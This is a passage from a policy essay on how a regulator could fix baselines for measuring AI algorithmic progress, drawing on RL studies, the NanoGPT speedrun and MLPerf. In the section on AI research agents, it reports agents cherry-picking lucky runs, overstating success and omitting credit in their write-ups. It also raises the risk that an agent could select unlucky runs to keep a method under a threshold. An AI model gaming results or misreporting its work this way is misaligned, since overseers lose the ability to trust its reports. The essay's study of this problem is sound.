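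Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and scores often improved with it switched off. They also reject memorization as a full explanation, because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 on MATH-500 with random rewards before its training collapsed. They propose that random rewards do less damage to strong models. For G attempts at a problem, of which n are correct, their formula for the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. This equals the total advantage that the correct attempts would have received under accurate rewards. The formula therefore implies that correct attempts receive zero advantage on average under random rewards, and it doesn't explain why scores would improve.

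The starting score of 65.6 also looks low. Hochlehnert's team measured 84.9 for a distilled model with less than a fifth as many parameters, using a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Chen's team trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens. If testing used the same limit, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within it.

Part of the effect may be due to chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with several algorithms. GRPO raised the score with one random seed and lowered it with another, while RLOO and REBEL, which lack GRPO's clipping and normalization, left it about the same. A regulator wouldn't have to settle this dispute if it trained the same starting model on random rewards with several seeds and credited a new method only with its gain over that control.

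### Baselines measured again

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores that seven popular reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported for their starting models with official or standardized scores. Most of the papers substantially understated what the model could do before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested.

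*Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of 49.4 on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3. With the higher score as the baseline, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5, and the model trained on format rewards scores 1.1 points below the baseline.

This subtraction isn't quite fair, because Chandak's team compared published figures without retesting the trained models, whose scores might also rise with better test settings. Hochlehnert's comparison is stronger evidence because it used the same test setup before and after training. In that comparison, the three methods raised this model's score by 12 to 15 points, so reinforcement learning with correct rewards does help, but by about half as much as the weak baseline suggests. The model's official instruction-tuned version scored 82.9,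 higher than all three.

Smaller reported gains held up less well. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several benchmarks for three models trained from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert's team measured 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 for the three, against 28.7 for the starting model. Only one method, DeepScaleR, gave significant improvements across benchmarks. It scored 37.0 on AIME 2024 and 30.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7 and 22.3 for the starting model.

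### How test settings depressed the starting scores

In pretraining, a badly chosen learning rate can weaken a baseline. In post-training experiments, a baseline can also score too low because the tester prompted it badly, even when its weights are exactly right.

Chat models are trained with a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Base models, which have only been pretrained, are not used to it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that applying the official template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from further training then came from the models adapting to the template, which only brought their scores back to what they had been without it. Instruction-tuned models do worse when the template is missing, so using one format for every model would put some at a disadvantage.

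The Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards.

Sampling settings also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, moved scores by up to 15 points in Hochlehnert's tests. Changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved them by up to 8. A low limit on output length cut off solutions before the model reached an answer. Running the same model on a different computing cluster changed one AIME 2024 score by 8 points.

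AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten random seeds for a benchmark this small. They measured a spread of about 4.8 points between runs of the distilled model. With that spread, two ten-seed averages would have to differ by more than about 4 points before a regulator could rule out sampling noise. This threshold does not account for the luck of which 30 questions the competition set.

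### ScaleRL as a reference recipe

The best public candidate for a reference recipe is ScaleRL, which Khatri's team assembled from existing techniques. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. They first tested individual choices on an 8-billion-parameter model, then removed components from the full recipe one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and then trained the same size of model for 100,000 GPU-hours.

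They tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. For a fixed starting model and set of training problems, they fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted the rest. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

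The formula separates methods that raise the performance ceiling from methods that reach it sooner. Longer answers, larger batches and a different loss function raised the ceiling. Running generation and training in parallel mainly saved time. Some changes that raised the ceiling looked worse in short runs.

This distinction creates a problem for the compute-equivalent gain. Solving the formula for the compute needed to reach a pass rate R gives

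C = C_mid · ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B).

If a new method halves C_mid and changes nothing else, its gain is 2 at every pass rate. If it raises the ceiling, the gain depends on the target pass rate R. Khatri's team found that calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of a simple recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. If we assume, for illustration, that B is 2 and the change doesn't affect C_mid, the gain is √((0.61 − R)/(0.52 − R)).

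| Target pass rate | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.24 |
| 0.45 | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | 2.35 |
| 0.55 | None: the baseline never reaches the target |

With a gain threshold of 1.25, the method would be lawful at the first target and restricted at the second. At the last target, the baseline could not match the method with any amount of compute, so the rule would need a separate limit on increases in the ceiling.

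The gain also depends on the rest of the recipe, as it did for the components of the Transformer. Removing the higher precision from the full ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the higher precision mattered again for Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

ScaleRL would be expensive to use as a legal test. A 16,000 GPU-hour run would occupy a cluster of sixteen GPUs for about six weeks, and the 100,000 GPU-hour run would take almost nine months. The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics, with one experiment that combines mathematics and code. Khatri's team leaves agents and multi-turn tasks to later work, although both now matter a great deal to companies. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how best to scale the compute spent on sampling answers. If better sampling rules keep appearing, the regulator will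 have to decide whether they count as new methods, as it must with rules for tuning optimizers.

### What a post-training baseline must fix

The regulator would have to name exact starting weights and run both the old and new methods from them. In Khatri's experiments, Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, so comparing different starting models could produce an apparent sixfold gain with no change in method. The regulator would also need more than one starting model, because Qwen and Llama responded so differently. A model with public pretraining data, such as Olmo 3, would let inspectors search that data for leaked test problems.

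However, a post-training test that starts from fixed weights can miss advances made in pretraining. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest strengthening a model's knowledge of a subject late in pretraining so that reinforcement learning needs less data and can work with less accurate rewards. A company could use that approach to move an advance from post-training into pretraining. The regulator would need at least one test of the whole process, from pretraining to the finished model.

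The baseline should also include the training tasks and the program that checks answers, because better tasks can improve a model without any change to the algorithm. The test problems should be newer than the starting model's training data, and there should be many more of them than in AIME. The regulator should search for the best prompt, temperature and answer length separately for the starting model and each trained model, with the same effort for each. It should run these tests itself, because a company could test its own method badly, just as it could tune that method badly.

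The measured gain depends on which compute is counted, even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose pretraining took 10²² operations, the old post-training method takes 10²¹, and a new one reaches the same score with 5 × 10²⁰. The gain is 2 if only post-training compute is counted, but about 1.05 if pretraining is included (1.1 × 10²² ÷ (1.05 × 10²²)). Counting only post-training fits better with the draft treaty, which limits post-training compute separately, but it would restrict methods that barely change the total compute needed to train a model.

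As with optimizers, the regulator should measure compute in operations rather than time. Khatri's team measures it in GPU-hours, so reducing the time that chips sit idle counts as an efficiency gain. The regulator should count the operations used to generate the model's attempts at problems as well as those used to update the model afterward.

Distillation is harder to account for. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024 in Hochlehnert's tests, while its starting model scored 12.3. The extra training took little compute only because DeepSeek had already trained the teacher. If the rule ignores the teacher's compute, copying a stronger model will look like an algorithmic advance, but if it counts all of that compute for every student, a method that makes copying much more efficient will show almost no gain.

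## What public speed contests show about ageing baselines

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, can show how quickly a fixed baseline falls behind because it keeps a dated record of many people improving the same recipe, whereas controlled experiments compare recipes at a single moment. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) invites anyone to train a language model to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Entrants may change nearly everything except the stream of training and test text. They publish their code, and the next entrant builds on it. Because losses vary from run to run, entrants must repeat the run until they can show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

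### The first three records

The contest began in May 2024 with Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. His recipe took 45 minutes. Nine days later, Jordan cut the time to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word order. In October, Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced Muon and cut it to 24.9 minutes.

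Muon's record is therefore a gain of 45 ÷ 24.9 = 1.81 over the first baseline, Karpathy's recipe, and 31.4 ÷ 24.9 = 1.26 over the second. A regulator that had frozen Karpathy's recipe as the baseline would have credited Muon with an extra factor of 1.43 that had nothing to do with Muon. A rule with a gain threshold of 1.5 would restrict Muon under the first baseline but permit it under the second.

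Published accounts of this record differ too. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives Muon's effect as a 21 percent cut in training time, measured only from the second baseline. Jordan (2024), in the optimizer's own documentation, *Muon*, puts the improvement at a factor of 1.35. The logged times give 1.26 for the first Muon record and 1.41 for an improved version a week later. These figures are hard to check further because the first Muon record is the only one of the first 21 records without a stored log.

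All these ratios measure time rather than compute, as AlgoPerf's scores do, and they cover only one small task. The seventh record cut the time from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes by upgrading PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, without changing how the model learned. When the organizers changed the timing rules in early 2025, the time for an unchanged recipe went from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. Over the longer run, time may be a better proxy for compute than these cases suggest. By February 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold and the amount of training text almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion tokens.

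Many records also combine several changes, as the second one did, so nobody can tell from the log how much each change contributed. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, Srivastava (2025) went back through the code and rebuilt two plain baselines with a modern architecture and tuned settings. The AdamW version took 10 minutes 15 seconds and the Muon version 6 minutes 7 seconds.

The best AdamW time in the contest was still 31.4 minutes, because entrants had stopped working on AdamW once Muon was ahead. The rebuilt AdamW baseline is three times as fast as that, and more than twice as fast as the record that introduced Muon. Muon's gain in the rebuilt comparison is 1.68, well above the 1.1 to 1.4 that Wen's and Qiu's teams measured in controlled comparisons. However, the rebuilt AdamW and Muon versions also differ in some other details that Srivastava couldn't easily eliminate by tuning.

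### How long a frozen baseline would have lasted

Suppose a regulator had frozen the then-current record as its baseline and set a gain threshold of 1.25. If training time is treated as a stand-in for compute, the contest's dates show how soon ordinary public practice would have passed that threshold.

| Record frozen as the baseline | Time (minutes) | First record at least 1.25 times as fast | Life of the baseline |
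|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | 31.4 | 9 days |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 4 months |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 | 15.2 | 10 days |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 4 days |
| 18 October 2024 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 19 days |
| 6 November 2024 | 8.2 | 5.03 | 13 days |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 | 3.95 | 19 days |
| 8 December 2024 | 3.95 | 3.142 | 36 days |
| 13 January 2025 | 3.142 | about 2.5 | 6 to 9 months |

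According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record training time stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to about 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. Many of the changes behind that drop had appeared only in the contest's code, so a regulator that relied on published papers would have missed them.

The record fell by another factor of 1.6 in about five months, reaching 1.43 minutes by March 2026. Progress then slowed. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments before taking 0.6 seconds off the record, bringing it to 81.2 seconds in May. In June, according to Wang (2026), an AI-driven entry cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. A baseline frozen in March would still have been within a factor of 1.11 of the June record.

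The short lives in late 2024 mostly reflect an old starting point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, classified all 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. The total speedup was 31-fold, which is the product, apart from rounding, of 6.7 from ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from ideas adapted from existing work, and 1.6 from ideas invented in the contest. The last factor includes 1.26 from Muon, which leaves a factor of about 1.27 for all other inventions combined.

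Much of the early progress came from adding known techniques to a 2019 design. If a regulator had added them before freezing the recipe, its baseline would have aged much more slowly. I wouldn't treat 6.7 as the exact effect of leaving them out, though. METR's researcher classified the records with the help of an AI model, and some of the imported software had only just been released, such as a faster attention library that entrants adopted in November 2024.

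METR later estimated that each 1 percent speedup took around $200 of human labor up to about the nineteenth record, and roughly $2,500, or 16 hours, after that. A gain of 1.25 is about 22 successive 1 percent speedups, so beating the early baselines by that much cost about $4,500, and beating the later ones cost about $56,000. The estimates rest on two interviews and an AI model's guesses at the hours behind each record, and they exclude the research in the papers that entrants borrowed from. They would have to be wrong by more than a factor of ten to reverse the comparison.

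How much of this carries over to larger models is less clear. Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233 instead of $576. That cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5. At 124 million parameters, the same month's recipes were 3.4 to 3.75 times as fast as Karpathy's. The two figures measure different things, but they are consistent with a gain that shrinks with scale.

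Some of the ideas clearly transfer. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that matching GPT-2's benchmark score cost $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 by January 2026, with many of the latest improvements coming from the speedrun. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that 600-fold drop. METR cites two separate analyses that estimate efficiency per operation grows by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year. At that rate, the gain measured against a frozen baseline would reach 1.25 in five to six months.

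### Retuning on the optimizer track

The speedrun has a newer track that removes most of these confusions. It holds the architecture, data and batch size fixed, and ranks entries by the number of training steps they need to reach a loss of 3.28, however long each step takes. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the initial parameters, and related settings such as the learning rate schedule. Since every step processes 524,288 tokens, the ratio between two entries' step counts is close to a compute-equivalent gain.

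*Leaderboard*, one project's copy of the standings, lists the baselines from 26 April 2026 as 5,625 steps for AdamW, and 3,600 and 3,500 for Muon with two settings. A better-tuned Muon soon needed only 3,325 steps. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used that version to test an AI research agent, on the grounds that a well-tuned baseline would leave little to gain from simple searches over settings. Retuning alone then brought Muon down to 3,250 steps.

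The saving of 75 steps is only 2.3 percent, so the reasoning was fair, but some new optimizers save less. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) introduces HyMUON, a variant that reaches about the same loss as the retuned Muon in 3,200 steps, a saving of 50. HyMUON's measured gain therefore depends on which Muon baseline it is compared with.

| Muon baseline | Steps | HyMUON's gain |
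|---|---|---|
| First April setting | 3,600 | 1.125 |
| Second April setting | 3,500 | 1.094 |
| Tuned | 3,325 | 1.039 |
| Retuned | 3,250 | 1.016 |

With a threshold of 1.05, HyMUON would be restricted research under either April baseline but lawful under the later two. If another retuning of Muon saved 50 more steps, HyMUON's advantage would disappear. To their credit, HyMUON's developers compared it against the strongest of the four baselines.

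Muon's retuning also raised its apparent gain over AdamW, from 1.61 to 1.73, because the AdamW baseline stayed at 5,625 steps.

Frozen settings can also favor the baseline, as happened when Qiu's team scaled Muon by a rule suited to AdamW. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) replaces the part of Muon that averages past gradients and keeps the rest of the 3,250-step recipe fixed, so the remaining settings suit the original Muon. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) warns about the same bias in its own tests on speedrun records.

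Even a heavily studied recipe can contain simple mistakes. *Faster Muon step, corrected learning rates*, a record from October 2025, halved Muon's learning rate a year after Muon entered the contest and shortened training by 30 steps. METR reports that an AI system called Station later found a setting that the compiled code had silently ignored for months.

### AI agents as tuners

Searching for better settings used to take people's time, but now it mainly takes chips. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI coding agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7, worked on the optimizer track for two weeks in spring 2026. They made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours, which a cluster of sixteen H200s could supply in just over five weeks. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record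 of 2,990.

The agents depended heavily on other people's work. They were good at searching over settings and combining published methods, and their best recipe used an optimizer variant that a human contestant had posted during those weeks. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check in one round, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Early on, they made a difference by telling the agents to keep going after they had beaten 3,500 steps.

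The company later ran 18 models on the same task, including GPT-5.5 again. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a best result of 2,726 steps, which Claude Fable 5 reached in under nine days. By then the human record was 2,600, so people were ahead again, though perhaps with some help from AI. Against a baseline frozen at 3,500 steps in April, reaching 2,800 steps would count as a gain of 1.25. Both the human record and the best agent passed that mark within months.

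A compute cap wouldn't have slowed any of this. Training a 124-million-parameter model for 3,000 steps takes about 10¹⁸ operations, a ten-thousandth of the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty. All 10,000 runs together would take about 10²² operations, roughly equal to that level.

On the main track, where people had already spent two years removing waste, agents found much less to remove. METR gave several models up to $10,000 each for computing and had them start from a record of 85.56 seconds. After METR re-ran the results, the improvement was about 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1 percent for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of their ideas good enough to accept but described most as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful on other models. These agents had days rather than weeks, and stronger models have come out since,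 so the figures probably understate what agents can now achieve.

The two sets of runs suggest that automated tuning with little compute shortens the useful life of a young baseline far more than that of a mature one. If the regulator runs the agents itself before it designates a recipe, it uses up the easy improvements, and later gains are more likely to come from new methods. Fourteen thousand chip-hours is less than half of what Semenov's team used for its optimizer comparison.

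This complicates including a tuning procedure in the baseline. Everyone can tell which settings a search over a fixed grid of values would have found, but what an AI agent finds depends on the model and the budget. In Prime Intellect's results, GPT-5.5 reached 3,234 steps in about a day, and Fable 5 reached 2,726 in its much longer run. A new method that needs 2,700 steps would have a gain of 1.20 over the first search and 1.01 over the second. The designation would have to name the agent, its budget and what it may read, or every new model release would in effect change the baseline without an announcement.

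People with AI assistance are getting faster too. In a pilot experiment for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what participants using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### Whether agents can find new methods

If agents could also invent methods, tuning a baseline in advance would protect it for a much shorter time. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents can do this. It gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The comparison was a human-written method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself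 from its previous mistakes.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that came from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

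Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When they couldn't make progress, they had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both also described their techniques at length while barely acknowledging the earlier work behind them.

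Newer models did better but had probably already been exposed to the human method. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, built its technique from a partial copy of that method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and abandoned it after several failed experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar result for two unpublished papers. Agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. This evidence covers only one post-training method and two papers, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the gap between tuning and invention will last.

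The inflated write-ups matter because an agent that can select lucky runs can select unlucky ones just as easily, which would help a company keep a method below the threshold. The speedrun's significance rule offers limited protection. A test at p < 0.01 passes one in a hundred recipes whose true average loss is exactly at the target. That is tolerable when an entrant tests a few ideas, but an agent that tested 10,000 such recipes would get about a hundred false passes.

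METR's agents showed the same problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make steady progress on the speedrun, but all of it disappeared when METR re-ran their final recipes. METR re-ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. An inspector could do the same with new random seeds, after the company has committed to its final code.

### How MLPerf keeps its references current

MLCommons, the consortium behind AlgoPerf, has also maintained baselines for years in MLPerf Training, a benchmark that compares computer systems by how fast they train standard models to a set quality. For each task, MLCommons publishes a reference implementation, working code that fixes the model, the data, the target and the permitted optimizers. In the main division, entrants may rewrite this code for their own chips, but must keep the same model and may change only certain hyperparameters.

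Faster chips shouldn't make a model learn more from each example. The organizers therefore run the reference repeatedly and record how much data it needs to reach the target at different batch sizes. An entry that needs significantly less data fails the check. An entrant who has found better settings can contribute them to the reference before the deadline. During the review period, entrants may borrow one another's hyperparameters and rerun their systems.

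This procedure keeps the baseline's tuning close to the best that any participant has disclosed. It could also work under a gain threshold, since a stronger baseline lowers everyone's measured gain and gives companies a reason to contribute. But companies would have to reveal settings they might prefer to keep secret, and a company could hold back its best settings until it needed them.

MLCommons also retires whole tasks when they no longer resemble current practice. In 2025 it replaced GPT-3 with the largest Llama 3.1 model as its main pretraining task, and later that year it replaced BERT, a language model from 2018, with a small Llama 3.1. Nobody can convert a training time on GPT-3 into one on Llama, but this is acceptable for MLPerf because it ranks the systems entered in each round against each other. A regulator would have to compare methods across the change, so each time it updated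 the baseline it would need to train the old and new recipes to the same loss, or to the same benchmark score if the data had changed, and publish the ratio between them.

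## What outsiders know of AI companies' internal recipes

Unlike MLPerf's entrants, the leading AI companies keep their recipes secret. Outsiders have to use short disclosures, executives' statements and the performance of finished models to infer how far those recipes are ahead of public ones.

### What companies disclose

Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, mainly to report safety tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training has three short paragraphs, and the third is about comparing test scores. In the first two, OpenAI says it filtered diverse datasets and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers, but it doesn't name the architecture or the optimizer.

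Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar section, which describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents but doesn't say which documents its classifiers keep. The section doesn't describe the architecture or optimizer either.

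European Union law requires companies to disclose a little more about their data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a form with a size range ticked for each kind of data. For text, OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". The next range down runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, a factor of 10,000. OpenAI names only one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and gives no proportions. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline both come from Common Crawl, so a company could fill in the form identically for either, although DCLM-Baseline had a gain of 2 to 3 over FineWeb-Edu.

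The form gives more detail about synthetic data. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialized models it doesn't name to generate some of Astra's training data. An inspector who had all of Astra's code and hyperparameters still couldn't rerun the recipe without that data or the models that produced it.

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese companies that release their models' weights, publish much more. DeepSeek has described how its V3 model saves memory when it looks back at earlier text, divides work among its experts, and learns to predict several tokens at once. Moonshot has named the optimizer behind Kimi K2. It has also published the AdamW learning rates it used, which let Wen's team question the gain Moonshot claimed for Muon. Outsiders cannot run the same check on gains that OpenAI and Anthropic measure internally. Neither Chinese company has released its training text, though,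 so outsiders know far more about their architectures than about their data.

### Barnett's catalogue

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* includes an inventory of what an open recipe contains. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had described using, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each innovation took to develop.

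Thirteen of the 36 do the same mathematics faster or spread it over more chips. Under a rule that counts operations, their gain would be about 1.0 no matter how much time they saved. Only four concern data or tokenization, although better data produced a larger gain than better recipes in the experiment that compared seven years of recipes and datasets.

DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for its own model. Four of the five took roughly 10²³ operations each to develop, thousands of times as many as the experiments in the original Transformer paper. Among the innovations that needed substantial training runs, the compute used for development rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, more new methods will come from companies with very large clusters, and several of those companies publish little about their training.

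The catalogue can't show how good any company's internal recipe is. Barnett left out closed developers and failed experiments, and didn't estimate the gain from each innovation. The catalogue also omits post-training, which is a serious gap because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an estimate that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Developers also tend to cite their own colleagues' work, which skews even the list of published methods. Still, a regulator could use the catalogue as a checklist of what was already public in 2024, to avoid mistaking those methods for new advances.

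### Yearly gains, in methods and in finished models

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers". He said that many are small, at about 1.2, some are about 2, and a very few are about 10. He guessed that they together produce roughly a fourfold gain each year. A company would need about eight small multipliers a year to reach that gain through them alone, and none of them would meet a gain threshold of 1.25.

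Amodei's fourfold figure includes better use of hardware as well as better methods. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it uses falls from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers restore that share to 60 percent, the company might record a multiplier of 1.5, although training takes as many operations as before. The post's author suspects that much of the fourfold figure comes from such double counting, and puts progress in the core learning algorithm at only about 30 percent a year since 2018. The author acknowledges having no experience training language models.

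In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. This estimate covers all sources of savings, including better data and post-training. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which seems far more than the differences in their algorithms could explain. Epoch attributes much of the discrepancy to data and to methods whose gains grow with scale. It also acknowledges that one of its own estimates wrongly assumed that every company had equally good software, which could have made progress look much faster than it was.

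Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the companies. They collected 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + period effect + company effect + remainder.

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after correcting for guessing, and C is its training compute. Tenfold more compute adds β, an estimated 0.789, to y, so a company effect of ν is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a factor of 2.3 over small developers, and Microsoft's 1.407 gives about 60.

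The company effect includes good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers, as well as training methods. Microsoft's factor is 26 times DeepSeek's, which is hard to believe as a difference in training methods alone. Microsoft's small Phi models, which relied heavily on synthetic data, probably explain much of its lead. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the coefficients imply factors of about 10 and 9, but neither effect is statistically significant. Based on the standard error alone, OpenAI's factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 550, and the compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates.

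The differences within companies matter more for choosing a baseline. After adjusting for developer and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark, the ratio was 186. Some of this variation is noise or specialization, but a single company clearly uses recipes that differ in efficiency.

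### The gap between open and closed models

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months and an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

These delays could be converted into a gap between recipes if both sides trained with equal compute. Four months would then correspond to a factor of 10^(4/12), or about 2.2, if software improved tenfold a year, and about 1.6 if it improved fourfold.

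However, developers of closed and open models don't have equal compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, combined. Developers with less compute can also train on a rival's outputs, which could bring several-fold savings, according to a guess in the newsletter. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. An open model that nearly matches a closed one might therefore come from an excellent recipe run with little compute, or from a mediocre recipe that used the outputs of a very good model.

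Setting a gain threshold would require comparing a leading company's current recipe with a public one at equal compute, but nobody has published such a comparison. The following example assumes an internal lead of 3.0.

### One example under three rules

Suppose the public recipe needs 10²² operations to reach a target score and has an efficiency of 1.0 by definition. Company A's internal recipe has an efficiency of 3.0, so it needs a third as many operations. Company B's has an efficiency of 1.5. A then finds a method that raises its efficiency to 3.3. B copies a method A was already using and doubles its efficiency to 3.0. A university raises the public recipe's efficiency to 1.4.

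The table measures each change against the situation before any of them happened, with a gain threshold of 1.25.

| Change | Gain over the public recipe | Gain over the developer's own recipe | Gain over the best existing recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, from 3.0 to 3.3 | 3.3, restricted | 1.1, lawful | 1.1, lawful |
| B, from 1.5 to 3.0 | 3.0, restricted | 2.0, restricted | 1.0, lawful |
| University, from 1.0 to 1.4 | 1.4, restricted | 1.4, restricted | 0.47, lawful |

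A regulator could fill in the last column only with access to the companies' secret recipes, for example if each company had deposited a sealed copy.

### One public baseline

If the baseline is public, anyone can rerun it and challenge its tuning. Every developer faces the same test and can work out the likely result in advance, and no company has to hand over its recipe to create the baseline.

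But company A is far over the threshold before it changes anything. If A changed a setting and made its recipe slightly worse, the new recipe would still count as a gain of 2.9. The regulator would have to either forbid A from training the way it already does or exempt its existing recipe. An exemption would make A's recipe the baseline in practice.

A better version of the rule would have A add only its new method to the public recipe. A could then keep the rest of its recipe private, and the measured gain might be close to the true 1.1. But the measured gain could also be much too low if the method depends on A's other secrets, as extra normalization depended on the rest of the design in Chen's experiments.

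As in MLPerf, a public baseline gives A a reason to publish. If A released its 3.0 recipe and the regulator adopted it as the baseline, the measured gain from A's next method would fall from 3.3 to 1.1. Under a halt this incentive would be harmful, because everyone still using the earlier public recipe could switch to it and get three times as much out of a run just below the compute cap.

### Each developer's own recipe

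Measuring A against itself gives 1.1, which is how much the new method helps A. The regulator doesn't have to compare companies or decide which is ahead.

The drawback is that the rule treats A and B unequally. It bars B from adopting a method that A uses every day, which protects A's lead. This result is defensible because, although B's copy leaves the world frontier where it was, it doubles what B can do with its largest legal run and lets two companies train at A's level instead of one. That might justify stopping B under a treaty meant to limit how many developers get close to superintelligence, but not under one meant only to hold the frontier in place.

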